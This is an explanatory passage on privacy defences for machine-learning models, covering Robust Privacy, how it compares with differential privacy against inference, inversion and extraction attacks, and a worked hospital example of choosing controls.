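*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that works when the model answers a query. It uses certified robustness, a technique for proving that small changes to an input can't change the label a model gives it. An input *x* has (*R*, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, every input within distance *R* of *x* gets the same label. Someone who sees only the label can tell *x* from another input of their choice within that distance with probability at most (1 + α)/2, which is 50.5% for α = 0.01.

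To get this property, the API makes *N* copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the most common label. If the top label's true share of the votes is at least *p*_A and no other label's share is above *p*_B, the radius is

*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard bell curve. With σ = 1, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the radius is 1.28. More noise tends to give a larger radius but a less accurate model.

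This defence protects the person whose record someone submits, who need not be in the training data. In one test, the attacker knows everything about a person except their age and sees that a model has labelled them high-risk. They query the model with different ages to find the youngest age, up to 60, that still gets the label. Without the defence, the median range of possible ages was 23.5 years. With σ = 1 and *N* = 5,000, it was 30.0 years, but the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 84.2%. With σ = 0.6, the range was 27.7 years and accuracy was 92.9%.

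That is a lot to give up for a few extra years of uncertainty. The attacker could still find the edge of the range to within 0.01 years with up to 100 queries, because the defence moved the edge without hiding it. The guarantee covers a single label, whereas differential privacy covers any number of queries to a model.

The results are better for model inversion, in which the attacker repeatedly alters an artificial face until the model recognises it as a particular person. The attack succeeded for 73% of people without the defence and for as few as 4% with it. When the defence reduced the success rate to 21%, the model was still 98.4% accurate, but reducing it to 8% lowered accuracy to 81.6%.

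Jin and colleagues also compared their method, Robust Privacy, with training under differential privacy. Both reduced the attack's success rate to 17%, but the model was only 61.7% accurate with differential privacy, compared with 95.0% with Robust Privacy. However, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that ε was above three million, so the comparison doesn't show how a model with a meaningful differential privacy guarantee would perform.

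Robust Privacy doesn't prevent model extraction. In tests on CIFAR10, the extracted copy became less accurate mainly when the original did. An attacker could therefore copy the protected model and look for weaknesses in the copy, though Jin and colleagues didn't test that chain, nor did they test membership or property inference. The method might weaken attacks that measure how stable a label is, but it doesn't provably hide who was in the training data.

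### Where a control does most

A control is most effective at the stage that contributes most to the attacker's final result. The insurer in the previous section wants a list of people who have both the illness and a history of alcohol dependence. The next table shows how reliable that list could be with different controls, using the same assumptions and δ = 0. The differential privacy figures are limits for any combination of attacks on the model, used together with imputation.

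| Control | Share of named people who have both |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Attribute attack made no better than imputation | 44% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 3 | At most 58% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | At most 16% |
| No access to the model | 6% |

Stopping the attribute attack leaves intact the membership stage, which reveals the illness. Limiting membership inference also weakens attribute attacks that rely on it. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* says the most obvious way to infer an attribute is to run a membership test for each possible value.

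The 16% limit assumes that everyone starts with the same 10% chance of membership. If the insurer learns about the district, the limit for people who live there rises to 52%, even though ε is still 1. The hospital group would therefore need to hide the district as well.

A guarantee at ε = 1 may also make this hospital's model too inaccurate to use. Humphries and colleagues note that the noise needed in training shrinks as the training set grows, and 1,000 patients is a small training set. If the model is useless at ε = 1, the group could sell access only to customers who don't hold lists of its patients. This would block the whole chain for the insurer, but not for someone who later obtains both the list and an account.

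Who can apply a control matters too. As Bellemans and colleagues point out, an organisation that uses someone else's model through an API can't add noise to the model's training. It may still be able to control the model's inputs and outputs. They also report that existing methods for choosing privacy technologies treat each threat separately, even though a new technology can introduce new threats.

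A developer might train a model on adversarial examples to stop attackers from using such examples to support membership inference. This training makes the model harder to fool, but *Amulet* (2025) cites evidence that it can also make privacy attacks easier. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) suggest in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* that overfitting and memorisation explain many such side effects, because a defence that changes either one also affects every attack that exploits it.

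The hospital group should therefore rerun the whole chain after adding a control, with a test attacker who knows about the control and can adapt to it. HAMP looked much stronger against attacks that relied on confidence values than against one designed to work without them. For instance, if the group stops returning confidence values, the test attacker should switch to querying the model with altered copies of each record, and should still have any answers that customers saved before the change.
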